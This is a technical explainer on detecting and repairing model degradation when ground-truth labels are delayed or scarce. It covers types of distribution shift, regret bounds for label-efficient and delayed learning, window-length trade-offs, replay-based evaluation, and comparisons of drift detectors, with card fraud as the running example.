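# Label scarcity in online learning: detecting and repairing model degradation with limited ground truth

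## Why deployed models need labels and how labels fall short

A deployed machine-learning model receives an open-ended stream of new cases and returns a prediction for each. A bank's fraud model, for instance, takes the details of a card payment (amount, merchant, country, hour) and returns a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The correct answer for a case is called its label, or ground truth, and the bank learns it only after the model has made its prediction. Online learning is the part of machine learning concerned with models that keep changing as labels come in.

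Models get worse over time because the world changes after their training data is collected. Degradation is a fall in performance relative to an earlier reference period. Comparing predictions with labels is the surest way to detect it, and training on fresh labels is the usual repair. Both need a steady supply of labels, which fraud teams, lenders, hospitals and advertisers mostly don't have.

### The predict-score-update loop

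In textbook online learning, the model makes a prediction and then the label arrives. The system uses the label to score the prediction and update a running error rate, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model. A model has full labels when every label arrives before the next prediction, and limited labels otherwise. Designers of stream algorithms often assume full labels, but *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), which compares ways to update fraud models, calls this assumption optimistic.

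Stripe, a payment company, reports in *How we built it* that about 1 in every 1,000 payments is fraudulent. A fraud model that scores 1,000 payments a day would therefore score roughly one fraudulent payment a day, or thirty a month. Even with full labels, that is little evidence for judging whether the model has degraded. A model that normally catches 80% of frauds, or 24 out of 30, would catch 20 or fewer in about one month in sixteen even if it had not changed.

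### Three kinds of change in the stream

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X, written P(X), while the relation between the input and the label Y, written P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, large foreign payments might become common after the bank signs up a chain of travel agencies. Each such payment is as risky as before, but the model may handle them badly because few of them appeared in its training data.

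Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, label shift occurs if a leak of card numbers raises fraud from 1 to 3 payments in 1,000 and the new thieves shop the same way as the old ones.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, when thieves move from electronics to small grocery purchases, the kinds of payments that the model rightly let through last month often become fraudulent. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the overall mix of purchases hardly changes. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, following an older convention in which any change in the joint distribution of X and Y is concept drift, "real" if P(Y|X) changes and "virtual" if only P(X) does. The narrow definition is more useful to an operator because the two kinds of change need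 different remedies.

Label shift and concept drift are easy to confuse, since label shift also alters P(Y|X). It does so in a very orderly way, though. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment x is fraudulent are

P(x | fraud) / P(x | genuine) × P(fraud) / P(genuine).

Label shift changes only the right-hand ratio. If fraud goes from 1 to 3 in 1,000, the odds for every payment roughly triple, the ranking of payments stays the same, and one correction factor fixes all the scores. No single factor can correct for concept drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes how to distinguish the two by checking whether the distribution of inputs within each outcome class has changed, which happens under concept drift but not label shift. The test needs enough labeled cases in every class, and at one fraud a day, fraud cases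 accumulate slowly.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) classes covariate shift as visible without labels, a change in class proportions as partly visible, and concept drift as invisible. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a test on 1.37 million consumer loans in which the label-free monitors' readings did not change at all when pure concept drift was injected. The monitors could not have detected this drift, because it altered only outcomes, and they had access only to loan features and scores computed from them. Input monitors can also flag changes that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation.

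### What an operator uses labels for

The most obvious use of labels is to measure a model's performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how label delay affects this, using a simulated classifier for mental-health outcomes that handles 300 cases a day. The classifier's precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. With instant labels, a simple detector that fires when precision drops more than 5% from baseline fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With labels a month or a year late, the detector never fired. The one-month result may reflect the length of the simulation, which ran for only 20 steps (about 33 days), 18 of them taken up by the delay. In a longer run, the detector might well have fired,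 a month late.

Labels are also used to train models. When labels arrive late, the newest labeled examples are already old, which weakens the case for updating the model after every label. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* compared models that update one example at a time, such as Adaptive Random Forest, with models that retrain on accumulated batches, such as XGBoost, on a real fraud problem and on generated data. Updating after each example did not perform better. One real dataset can't show that this holds in every field, but a fraud team with late labels probably loses little by retraining in batches.

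Teams also need labels to check that an update helped, which is the use they most easily forget. A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, and only labels for cases that came in after the switch will show it. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a new model that predicts purchases after ad clicks. The test ran for eight days on 10% of the traffic of the video app Kwai. A purchase counts if it comes within 30 days of the click, so they computed the results only once that window had closed for every click in the test. The model updates every hour, so it had gone through hundreds of updates before the first day's figures were final.

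### The ways labels fall short

Labels can come late. The label delay, d, which many authors call "verification latency", is the number of time steps between a prediction and the arrival of its label. With full labels, d = 0, though some authors count this as a delay of one step. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes a fixed delay from a random one that follows a probability distribution, and treats a label that never comes as having infinite delay.

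Labels can also be few, usually because someone has to be paid to produce them. The label rate, r, is the fraction of predictions whose labels are ever observed. A label budget is the number of labels an operator can buy or request in a given period.

A single device covers both shortages. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, give the prediction made at time t an observation time oₜ, the moment at which its label becomes available. It can be t, any later time, or infinity. The labeled data in hand at time t are then

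Sₜ = { (xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t },

and any measurement, update or check at time t that relies on true labels has to draw on this set. The delay of a case is oₜ − t, and r is the share of cases for which oₜ is finite. With a fixed delay, the most recent prediction whose label can be known now is the one made at t − d, the label frontier.

Suppose the fraud model's labels are delayed by 120 days, a common observation window in payments. At any moment, 120,000 payments are still within that window. After a year of operation, 245,000 have passed it. If the bank learns the labels of a random 5% of those, it has 12,250 labels, of which about 12 are frauds.

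In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) classified streams by whether labels arrive promptly or late and whether all or only some of the data is labeled. They noted that most work on partly labeled streams assumed prompt labels, and that streams whose labels are both late and few had not been thoroughly studied. A bank or hospital is more likely to face this combination than any other.

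The two numbers don't capture which labels are missing, and that also matters. In the card-fraud system described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), investigators quickly label the payments that raised an alert, and the other labels arrive later. The early labels therefore come from a sample that the model selected. If the bank declines a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine.

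In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that users of the shopping app Taobao who often buy after clicking also buy sooner, and that users who request many refunds request them sooner. The labels that arrive first are therefore not a random sample of the labels to come.

A late label also tends to look like a negative one while it is on its way. A payment with no complaint after a day is either genuine or a fraud that nobody has reported yet. Li and colleagues write the relation for ad clicks as

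p(early) = p(final) × F,

where p(early) is the rate of positives seen after a short wait, p(final) the rate after the full window, and F the share of eventual positives that have shown up by the end of the short wait. If the early fraud rate doubles, p(final) may have doubled, or customers may simply be reporting faster. Early labels alone cannot separate the two. Refunds add a twist, since a purchase that has already turned the label positive can later turn it back.

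Sometimes the operator has only a proxy label, a cheaper or faster signal used in place of the true one. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) gives the standard example from web advertising, where a click arrives within seconds but any sale takes hours or days. In other cases, labels stop altogether after launch. The model starts from a labeled training set, but every later oₜ is infinite, so nobody can confirm its accuracy again.

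### How long the wait is

Published delays for card fraud differ widely because they measure the time to different events. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the moment the card was blocked in a working detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some cardholders report a fraud weeks afterwards. Solozobov gives 30 to 180 days for disputes, chargebacks (payments reversed through the cardholder's bank) and investigations to produce an outcome.

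Genuine payments take even longer to label because no event confirms them. The bank has to wait until the time for complaints runs out, and Visa cardholders usually have up to 120 days, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. In the running example, most frauds therefore get a label within days, but the bank needs about four months to be sure about the other 999 payments in each thousand.

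Labels take much longer to arrive in consumer credit, where Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to mature. Regulators account for this wait in their rules. For example, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has lenders compute default ratios over a 12-month observation window.

In medicine, the outcome needed to label a prediction may take months or years to appear. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* adds that labels are costly as well as slow to obtain after deployment.

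Advertisers partly control how long labels take to arrive. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) reported purchases and other conversions up to a month after the ad. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) reported that advertisers could set the window in which a conversion counts anywhere from 2 hours to 90 days. A shorter window gives faster labels but misses conversions that happen after it closes.

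Whether a label delay is long depends on how fast the data is changing. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time the drift takes. It calls a ratio of 0.25 safe, because labels arrive before the new pattern has replaced the one that produced them. At a ratio of 1, the labels mix old and new patterns, and at 2, the old pattern is gone before its labels arrive. If fraudsters take 60 days to change their habits and labels take 120, the ratio is 2. If the habits change overnight, any delay is unsafe by this measure. Calculating the ratio requires knowing how long the drift lasts, which the experimenters knew because they had generated the data.

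### What each regime permits

Six responses to model degradation are common. Per-sample updating adjusts the model after each label. Error-based detection tracks the running error rate and raises an alarm when it rises. Retraining on a window refits the model on a recent stretch of labeled cases. Active labeling uses the label budget on cases the operator chooses. Label-free correction adjusts the model using only unlabeled inputs, so it must assume a particular kind of shift, usually covariate or label shift. Where none of these is safe, the operator can still rely on alerting, which means monitoring the inputs and scores and calling in a person when they look unusual.

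| Label regime | Per-sample updating | Error-based detection | Retraining on a window | Active labeling | Label-free correction | Only alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels (d = 0, r = 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No need | Rarely needed | No need |
| Late (d > 0, r = 1) | Yes, on old cases | Yes, at least d steps late | Yes, up to the label frontier | Only if an expert can answer sooner than d | Yes, for cases past the frontier | While waiting |
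| Few (d = 0, r < 1) | On the labeled share | Yes, but slower | If the window holds enough labels | Yes, the main tool | Yes | Between labels |
| Late and few (d > 0, r < 1) | Little to gain | Late and slow | Needs a long window | Only if an expert can answer sooner than d | Yes | Much of the time |
| Observed only for some decisions | Risks bias | Only for the observed decisions | After correcting for the selection | Yes, on cases that would otherwise go unseen | Yes | For the unseen decisions |
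| Proxy only | On the proxy | Detects changes in the proxy's error | On the proxy | Yes, if true labels are for sale, to check the proxy | Yes | When proxy and inputs disagree |
| Absent (oₜ = ∞ for every case) | No | No | No | No | Only if the assumed kind of shift is right | Otherwise |

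## What a limited supply of labels can and cannot achieve

Without labels, no method can detect every fall in accuracy, however much unlabeled data it has. A model can still learn from few or late labels, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much worse it learns.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in every part of its input space. In world A, nothing changes after launch. In world B, the true labels flip in one region that holds 10% of the inputs, so positive cases there become negative and vice versa. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the predictions, because the model hasn't changed. In the flipped region, the model is now right only 5% of the time, and its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 86%.

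A label-free test is any rule that turns inputs and model outputs into a decision to raise an alarm or not. It can use the model's confidence, its internal activations, its disagreement with other models, the old training data and random numbers. All of these have the same distribution in A and B, so

P(alarm in B) = P(alarm in A).

A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in A will detect the flip only 5% of the time in B, and more inputs won't improve that rate. A label-free estimate of accuracy also has the same average value in both worlds. Since the true accuracies differ by nine points, that average must be off by at least 4.5 points in at least one of them.

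A few labels are enough to distinguish the two scenarios. If the operator labels 100 random cases and raises an alarm at ten or more errors, the false-alarm rate is about 3% and the test detects the flip about 90% of the time.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe concept drift as the label depending on time even when the input is known. That dependence may not be visible in the inputs, which is why Solozobov's loan monitors did not detect it.

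The argument fails if the operator can rule out world B. Assuming covariate shift rules it out by definition. Under label shift, a rise in the share of positives changes the mix of inputs (as long as the classes look different), so the inputs carry information about the rise. The operator may also have reason to think that whatever changes the labels also affects the inputs. For example, thieves who change their targets might also change the hours at which they shop. Every label-free estimator of accuracy relies on some assumption like these, which the unlabeled data alone can't confirm.

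When labels arrive d steps late, the same problem remains, but only for predictions whose labels have not yet arrived. The two-worlds argument applies to each of these predictions, so without further assumptions, no method can detect a flip until at least d steps after it happens.

### Regret, and the cost of having few labels

Theorists usually measure the cost of missing labels by regret. The forecaster has N experts, which are fixed candidate predictors, such as ten versions of a fraud model with different settings. In each of n rounds it follows one of them and loses 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Regret is the extra loss over the best fixed expert:

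Rₙ = Lₙ − minᵢ Lᵢ,ₙ,

where Lₙ is the forecaster's total loss and Lᵢ,ₙ the total loss of expert i. A regret of 1,500 means 1,500 more mistakes than the expert that turned out best. If all ten experts are bad, a forecaster with low regret is bad too.

With full labels, the lowest regret a forecaster can guarantee is √(n ln N), up to a constant factor. This guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one an opponent chooses to maximize the regret.

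Now suppose that the forecaster can ask for only m labels. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds for this case, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, set out a simple algorithm that achieves the upper one. The forecaster gives each expert a weight and follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight. After each prediction it tosses a biased coin and asks for the label with probability m/n. When it gets a label, it reduces the weights of the experts that were wrong, counting each observed loss n/m times over to stand in for the losses it didn't observe. The expected regret is at most

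n√(2 ln N / m).

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose one expert always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the outcomes are tosses of a coin that is slightly biased one way or the other. It takes about 1/ε² labels to find the direction of a bias of size ε. If the bias is about 1/√m, then m labels are too few to tell reliably which expert is better, and the forecaster loses roughly 1/√m in each of the n rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound of 0.14 n/√m for two experts.

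The regret per round is therefore of order √(ln N / m), where m is the number of labels, so making more predictions without more labels does not reduce it.

For a million rounds and ten experts, and leaving out constants, the worst-case bound with full labels is about 1,500 extra mistakes. If the forecaster sees one label in 100 (m = 10,000), the bound rises tenfold, to about 15,000.

These bounds can be useless for rare events. At the rate Stripe reports, a million card payments contain about 1,000 frauds, so a rule that lets every payment through makes about 1,000 mistakes, and a guarantee of at most 15,000 extra mistakes is too loose to be useful. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives a tighter bound for losses that vary little, of order √(Q n ln N / m), where Q is the squared difference between an expert's loss and its average loss,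 summed over all rounds and experts. If each of the ten experts errs once in 1,000 payments, Q is about 10,000 and the bound falls to about 1,500, which is still more than the 1,000 mistakes made by letting every payment through. The difficulty is that 10,000 random labels contain only about ten frauds.

Some problems need far fewer labels than the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents a forecaster that requests labels mainly when the experts disagree. It has the same worst-case guarantee as a forecaster that sees every label. If one expert beats every other by at least Δ in expected loss in every round, it uses only about √n/Δ² labels over n rounds, ignoring logarithms. With n = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels, a tenth of the total. With Δ = 0.03, the formula gives more than a million, so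 it guarantees no saving. The method saves most when one expert is clearly better, but an operator often doesn't know in advance whether one is.

The theory also gives a rough idea of how many labels are worth buying. Suppose a label costs as much as a mistake. The total cost of m labels is then about

m + n√(ln N / m),

which is smallest when m is about (n² ln N / 4)^(1/3). In the example this means buying about 8,300 labels, for a total cost of about 25,000. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no forecaster can beat the order n^(2/3) in this setting. If mistakes cost much more than labels, as they do in fraud, the best number of labels is higher.

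### The cost of delay

When every label arrives but each is d steps late, the best worst-case regret is of order

√((d+1) n ln N).

For a million rounds, ten experts and a delay of 100, this is again about 15,000, ten times the full-label figure. In the worst case, a delay of 100 steps raises the figure about as much as losing 99 of every 100 labels.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) explains the bound, starting with an older method for a fixed delay of d rounds. The forecaster runs d+1 separate copies of an ordinary algorithm and uses them in turn. By a copy's next turn, the label for its last prediction has arrived, so each copy runs as if there were no delay. Each copy plays only n/(d+1) rounds and has regret of order √(n ln N / (d+1)). Summing the regret of all d+1 copies gives the bound, which is of order √((d+1) n ln N).

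Separate copies don't share what they learn, and an opponent can make this waste unavoidable by holding the outcome constant for a block of d+1 steps before choosing a new one. The forecaster gets no label from a block until the block is over, so it can make the same mistake d+1 times. The game then amounts to n/(d+1) rounds with stakes d+1 times as high, which is why delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems.

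In a stochastic problem, the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. An old label is as informative as a new one, and the order in which labels arrive doesn't matter. The forecaster is only missing the latest few labels, as if it had started a little late. Joulani and colleagues show that the delay then adds at most

Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

to the expected regret, where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of labels for that option that are pending at once. With nine options that are each worse by 0.05 and a delay of 100, this comes to at most 45 extra mistakes. In the adversarial case, the same delay raised the bound by more than 13,000.

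Joulani and colleagues had matching lower bounds only for the case where each label reveals how every expert would have done. If the forecaster learns only the loss of the option it chose (bandit feedback), multiplying gives too high a rate. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) credits later work with the correct rate, √(nN) + √(nd ln N). In the example this is about 18,000, compared with about 32,000 for the separate-copies method.

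When delays vary, the number of copies needed depends on how many labels are pending at once, so a few extremely long delays do little harm. For independent random delays with a mean of 100, Joulani and colleagues' formula gives an expected maximum of about 200 pending labels over a million rounds.

For the card-fraud model, the bounds for the two kinds of problem differ greatly. Its labels arrive after 120 days, or 120,000 payments. Over a year of 365,000 payments and with ten experts, the adversarial bound is about 318,000 mistakes, which is too high to be useful. If payments were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the delay would add at most 60 mistakes for each expert that errs once more per 2,000 payments than the best one. But a fixed distribution rules out drift, which is the reason for monitoring the model. The fraud team's real situation lies somewhere between these two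 cases, but the team can't tell where from the bounds.

### Late and few at once

If receiving only one label in 100 carries a tenfold penalty, and a delay of 100 carries another, the work of Ryabchenko and colleagues implies that the penalty for both together is much smaller than the hundredfold penalty from multiplying them.

Ryabchenko and colleagues study a forecaster that can track only C past rounds at a time. For example, an advertising platform may have to keep a user's session open to find out whether the user buys anything, and it can't keep every session open. With a fixed delay of d rounds, the platform needs d+1 open sessions to see every label. They prove that, when a label reveals every expert's loss, a constant number of open sessions is enough to get the best possible order of regret, however long the delay.

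Their method divides the rounds into batches of b. The forecaster sticks with one expert throughout a batch and tracks one randomly chosen round from it. Two open sessions are enough if b is at least d. The regret is at most

12√(nb ln N) + 3√(nd ln N).

Tracking one round in b is the same as having a label rate of 1/b, so this bound also applies when labels are both late and few. The regret is of order √(n(b+d) ln N), so the two penalties add inside the square root instead of multiplying. With b = 100 and d = 100, the regret is about 21,000 without the constants, which is 14 times the full-label figure.

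This is because a long delay already makes most labels redundant in the worst case. If the opponent changes the outcome only once every d+1 steps, one label from each block of d+1 steps contains as much information as all the labels in that block. A bank with a delay of 120,000 payments would therefore barely improve its worst-case bound by labeling all its payments instead of 5%. This comparison is a poor guide to the bank's labeling budget, though, because the bound is useless at either rate.

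When delays vary from round to round, the forecaster needs to track about log n rounds at once, or roughly 14 when n is one million (again up to a constant factor). This holds if it knows each delay in advance. It also holds, with an extra term that grows with the longest delay, if the forecaster can stop tracking a round early and knows an upper limit on the delays. In that case, it sets a random waiting time for each round, so that the chance of waiting long enough for a label delayed by d rounds is roughly proportional to 1/d. It then gives more weight to the long-delayed labels that do arrive, to make up for those it abandoned. If the forecaster doesn't know the delays and can't drop a round, the known guarantees require tracking many more rounds at once, up to the order of √n.

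Under bandit feedback and a fixed delay, the number of slots needed is of order N/ln N or d, whichever is smaller. In all these cases the forecaster picks the rounds to track without looking at their outcomes. A bank that follows up only the payments its model flagged doesn't meet this condition.

### When the best answer keeps moving

Regret against the best fixed expert is a strange goal if the world is changing, because the best fixed expert may be bad in every period. Dynamic regret compares the forecaster with a sequence of decisions u₁, …, u_T that can change over time:

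Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ).

Here T is the number of rounds, xₜ is the forecaster's decision (the model's parameters, for example) and fₜ is the loss in round t. Nobody can keep up with a target that jumps anywhere at any time, so the bounds depend on how far the target travels in total. This is its path length,

P = Σ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖.

Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, give an algorithm whose dynamic regret is of order

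√(d̄ T (P+1)),

where d̄ is the average delay, counted so that a label with no delay has d = 1. Delay and movement multiply each other inside the square root. With a delay of 100 steps and a path length of 3, the bound is about 20 times what it would be for an undelayed, stationary target. The algorithm runs several copies of gradient descent with different learning rates, updates them whenever delayed feedback comes in, and shifts weight toward the copies that do best. It doesn't need to know P beforehand.

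Wan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(d T (P+1)), with d now the maximum delay. The following construction shows where such a bound comes from. If the decision space has width 1, a path length of P lets the target jump P times and stay fixed in between for stretches of about L = T/(P+1) rounds. Within each stretch, an opponent repeatedly picks a direction at random, rewards it for d rounds, and withholds feedback until those rounds are over, so the forecaster can only guess. The best fixed decision in hindsight gains from whichever direction came up more often in the stretch. With L/d random picks, the surplus is typically about √(L/d) picks worth d rounds each, or √(dL). Over T/L stretches this adds up to T√(d/L), which is √(d T (P+1)).

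If the delay is longer than L, the target moves again before the feedback about its last position arrives, so no algorithm can track it and the regret grows in proportion to T.

The upper and lower bounds match when the average delay is close to the maximum. This is true for the bank because nearly all its payments are genuine and get a label only after the full 120 days. It is also true for any stream in which usually nothing happens.

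The bound assumes that decisions stay within a region of known size. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its bound is √((M² + MP)(T + D)) up to logarithmic factors, where D is the sum of all delays and M is the largest distance of the target from the origin.

### How long a window to use

A toy model gives a rough sense of how many days of labels an operator should average over, which worst-case bounds don't provide. The model is only an illustration, and real drift is rarely so simple.

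Suppose a quantity, such as a model's error rate, changes by v per step. The operator estimates it by averaging the labels in a window of w steps that ends at the label frontier. Each label gives a noisy reading of the quantity, with standard deviation σ, and a fraction r of cases have labels.

The middle of the window lies d + w/2 steps in the past, so the average is out of date by v(d + w/2). The window contains rw labels, so the noise in the average is about σ/√(rw). Adding the two gives

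error ≈ v(d + w/2) + σ/√(rw).

A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate staler. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window,

w = (σ² / (v² r))^(1/3),

and putting this back into the formula gives

smallest error ≈ vd + 1.5 (vσ²/r)^(1/3).

In this example, σ is 0.5, the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no label can have, and v is 0.00001, a drift of one percentage point per 1,000 predictions.

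| Label rate r | Best window | Labels in it | Error with no delay | Error with d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,357 steps | 1,357 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 6,300 steps | 63 | 0.095 | 0.145 |

Cutting the labels a hundredfold makes the error without delay a little under five times as large, because that error is inversely proportional to the cube root of r. The operator can partly compensate for having fewer labels by using a longer window. The delay adds 0.05 to the error in both rows, whatever the window length.

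The formula also helps in deciding whether to spend money on more labels or faster ones. With these numbers, label scarcity causes more error than label delay until about 7% of cases have labels. Beyond that point, eliminating the delay would reduce error more than labeling every case would.

After a sudden jump, the estimate doesn't react for d steps, then takes another w steps to catch up fully. At a label rate of 0.01, with the best window for slow drift, the estimate would take 6,300 steps to stop reflecting the old level.

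An operator can get below the floor of vd by fitting a line to the labels and extending it to the present if the drift continues at the same speed, although extrapolation adds noise. But a quantity that was rising at speed v up to the label frontier may since have kept rising or started falling at that speed. The labels are the same in both cases, while the present values differ by 2vd, so any estimate must be wrong by at least vd in one of them unless the inputs give some hint of which way the quantity went.

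## Comparing full and limited labels on the same data

An operator can measure how much a label shortage reduces accuracy on a particular stream, which worst-case bounds don't show. This takes two replays of old data whose labels have since arrived, one with each label supplied immediately and one with the real delay and label rate.

### Replaying one stream twice

The replay needs each case's inputs as they stood at prediction time, its true label, and the time that label became known. It has three steps.

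1. In the full run, the model goes through the cases in time order. It predicts each case, receives the label and can train on it before the next case.
2. In the limited run, the same starting model goes through the same cases, but a queue holds each label back until its real arrival time. Labels that the operator would never have seen stay hidden from the model.
3. The operator scores both runs on the same cases, using the prediction each model made when the case arrived. The scoring can use every label. The model, its drift detector and the person tuning them can use only labels released so far.

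Both runs must use the same model, computing budget and rules for choosing settings. Otherwise, the difference in scores may not be due to the labels.

The bank in the running example must leave out its latest 120 days of payments because their labels aren't final, so a year of records gives 245 days to replay. Neither run can include declined payments, because they have no labels. Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that scoring only the cases with known outcomes can bias the result. The bank's replay measures how much late labels hurt the model's performance on accepted payments, and the effect across all payments may be different.

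If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a rule that lets every payment through is 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a poor score for fraud detection. Recall, the share of frauds caught, is more useful, but the bank should compute it over a long stretch of payments. At this fraud rate, a window of 1,000 payments contains no fraud about 37% of the time, which leaves recall undefined (zero divided by zero). Prati and de Faria point out that software often fills in 0 or 1 in such cases, which creates artificial jumps in the monitoring charts.

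### The accuracy gap and the recovery ratio

The accuracy gap is the difference between the two runs:

accuracy gap = A_full − A_limited.

To test a method for coping with the shortage, the operator adds a third run, which uses the method and has the same limited labels. The recovery ratio is the share of the gap that the method wins back:

recovery ratio = (A_method − A_limited) / (A_full − A_limited).

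Suppose a model is 90% accurate with full labels and 82% accurate with limited labels, and a method raises the limited-label accuracy to 86%. The method recovers 4 of the 8 points in the gap, so its recovery ratio is 0.5. The ratio is negative if the method lowers accuracy. It can also exceed 1, usually because the method produces a better model in general.

A fourth run, using the method with full labels, checks for this. If it scores 94%, the method adds 4 points with either full or limited labels, and the label shortage still lowers the score by 8 points. If it scores 90%, the method does make up for missing labels.

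The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. With 2,000 scored cases, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap may be noise. Dividing by it can give almost any ratio. It is safer to report the gap next to the ratio and to repeat the replay on several stretches of data.

### When the best method changes

In *Structuring the Processing Frameworks for Data Stream Evaluation and Application*, Komorniczak, Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski (2024) compared label delays on synthetic streams of 500 chunks, each with 250 cases. Labels arrived 1, 10, 20 or 60 chunks late, and the one-chunk delay served as the full-label case. They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes.

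One of the models tested was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data comes in. It trained on each chunk once the labels arrived. On streams with five sudden drifts, it scored 79.1% with prompt labels, 6.6 points less when labels were 20 chunks late, and 18.5 points less when they were 60 chunks late. With ten drifts, a new pattern began about every 50 chunks, so labels that were 60 chunks late always described a pattern that had already ended. The tree scored 51.0% in that case, little better than guessing.

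Komorniczak and colleagues also paired a small neural network with different drift detectors and retrained it only after an alarm. One detector, DDM, tracks the error rate, which requires labels, while another, OCDD, uses only the inputs. The network's balanced accuracy on the streams with five drifts was as follows:

| Delay in chunks | With DDM | With OCDD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
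| 20 | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| 60 | 57.2% | 60.7% |

DDM does better than OCDD when labels arrive promptly, but worse at every longer delay. With DDM as the baseline, switching to OCDD at a delay of 20 chunks gives a recovery ratio of (70.7 − 68.9) / (76.8 − 68.9), or about 0.23. OCDD also needed labels for only 1.4% of chunks, while DDM needed them for nearly all. On streams with more frequent drifts, OCDD did better even with prompt labels. It could detect these drifts only because they also changed the inputs, and an operator can't assume that drifts will do so.

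### Missing labels and late labels

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 16 detector configurations on seven synthetic streams. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four drifts, 20,000 cases apart. The drifts were either abrupt or spread over 500 cases. In one experiment, 95% to 99% of the labels were missing, and in another, every label arrived 1,000 to 10,000 cases late. The detectors monitored a Hoeffding tree, which was reset after each alarm, and each configuration ran 30 times.

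The survey includes full labels only in an illustration with one detector, ADWIN, on one kind of stream. In that illustration, delayed labels lowered the tree's accuracy and lengthened its recovery after each drift. The main tables compare missing labels with late ones, so they show how rankings depend on the kind of shortage but not how much they differ from a ranking with full labels.

The table below shows how many of the 28 abrupt drifts each detector found, summing the medians from the seven streams. The last column gives the range of median alarm counts per stream when labels were late.

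| Detector | 99% of labels missing | Labels 10,000 cases late | Alarms per stream, late labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 20 | 19 | 0–36 |
| ECDD | 18 | 28 | 66–159 |
| STEPD | 17 | 28 | 24–85 |
| HDDM_W | 16 | 28 | 4–23 |
| DDM | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0–17 |
| ADWIN | 10 | 22 | 0–11 |
| STUDD | 0 | 3 | 0–2 |

EDDM found more drifts than almost any other detector when labels were missing, but fewer than any other label-based detector when labels were late. ADWIN did poorly with missing labels, probably because it received only about 200 labels between drifts. With late labels, it received all 20,000 and found more than twice as many drifts.

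A detector that raises many alarms can find drifts by chance. One based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test found all 28 drifts in both experiments, but it raised more than 1,500 alarms per stream, so some were bound to fall just after a drift. HDDM_W's results with late labels are the most convincing because it found every drift with few alarms.

Two of the survey's other measures are misleading. With 99% of labels missing, the survey reports a median of 378 DDM alarms on a stream called Mixed. But that stream has only about 1,000 labels, and DDM needs at least 30 before it can raise an alarm, so at most 33 separate alarms are possible. The count probably includes the same alarms many times. About 100 cases pass between labels, so four alarms that each stay on until the next label would give a count of about 400. If so, Alencar and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that DDM has a high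 rate of false alarms with missing labels.

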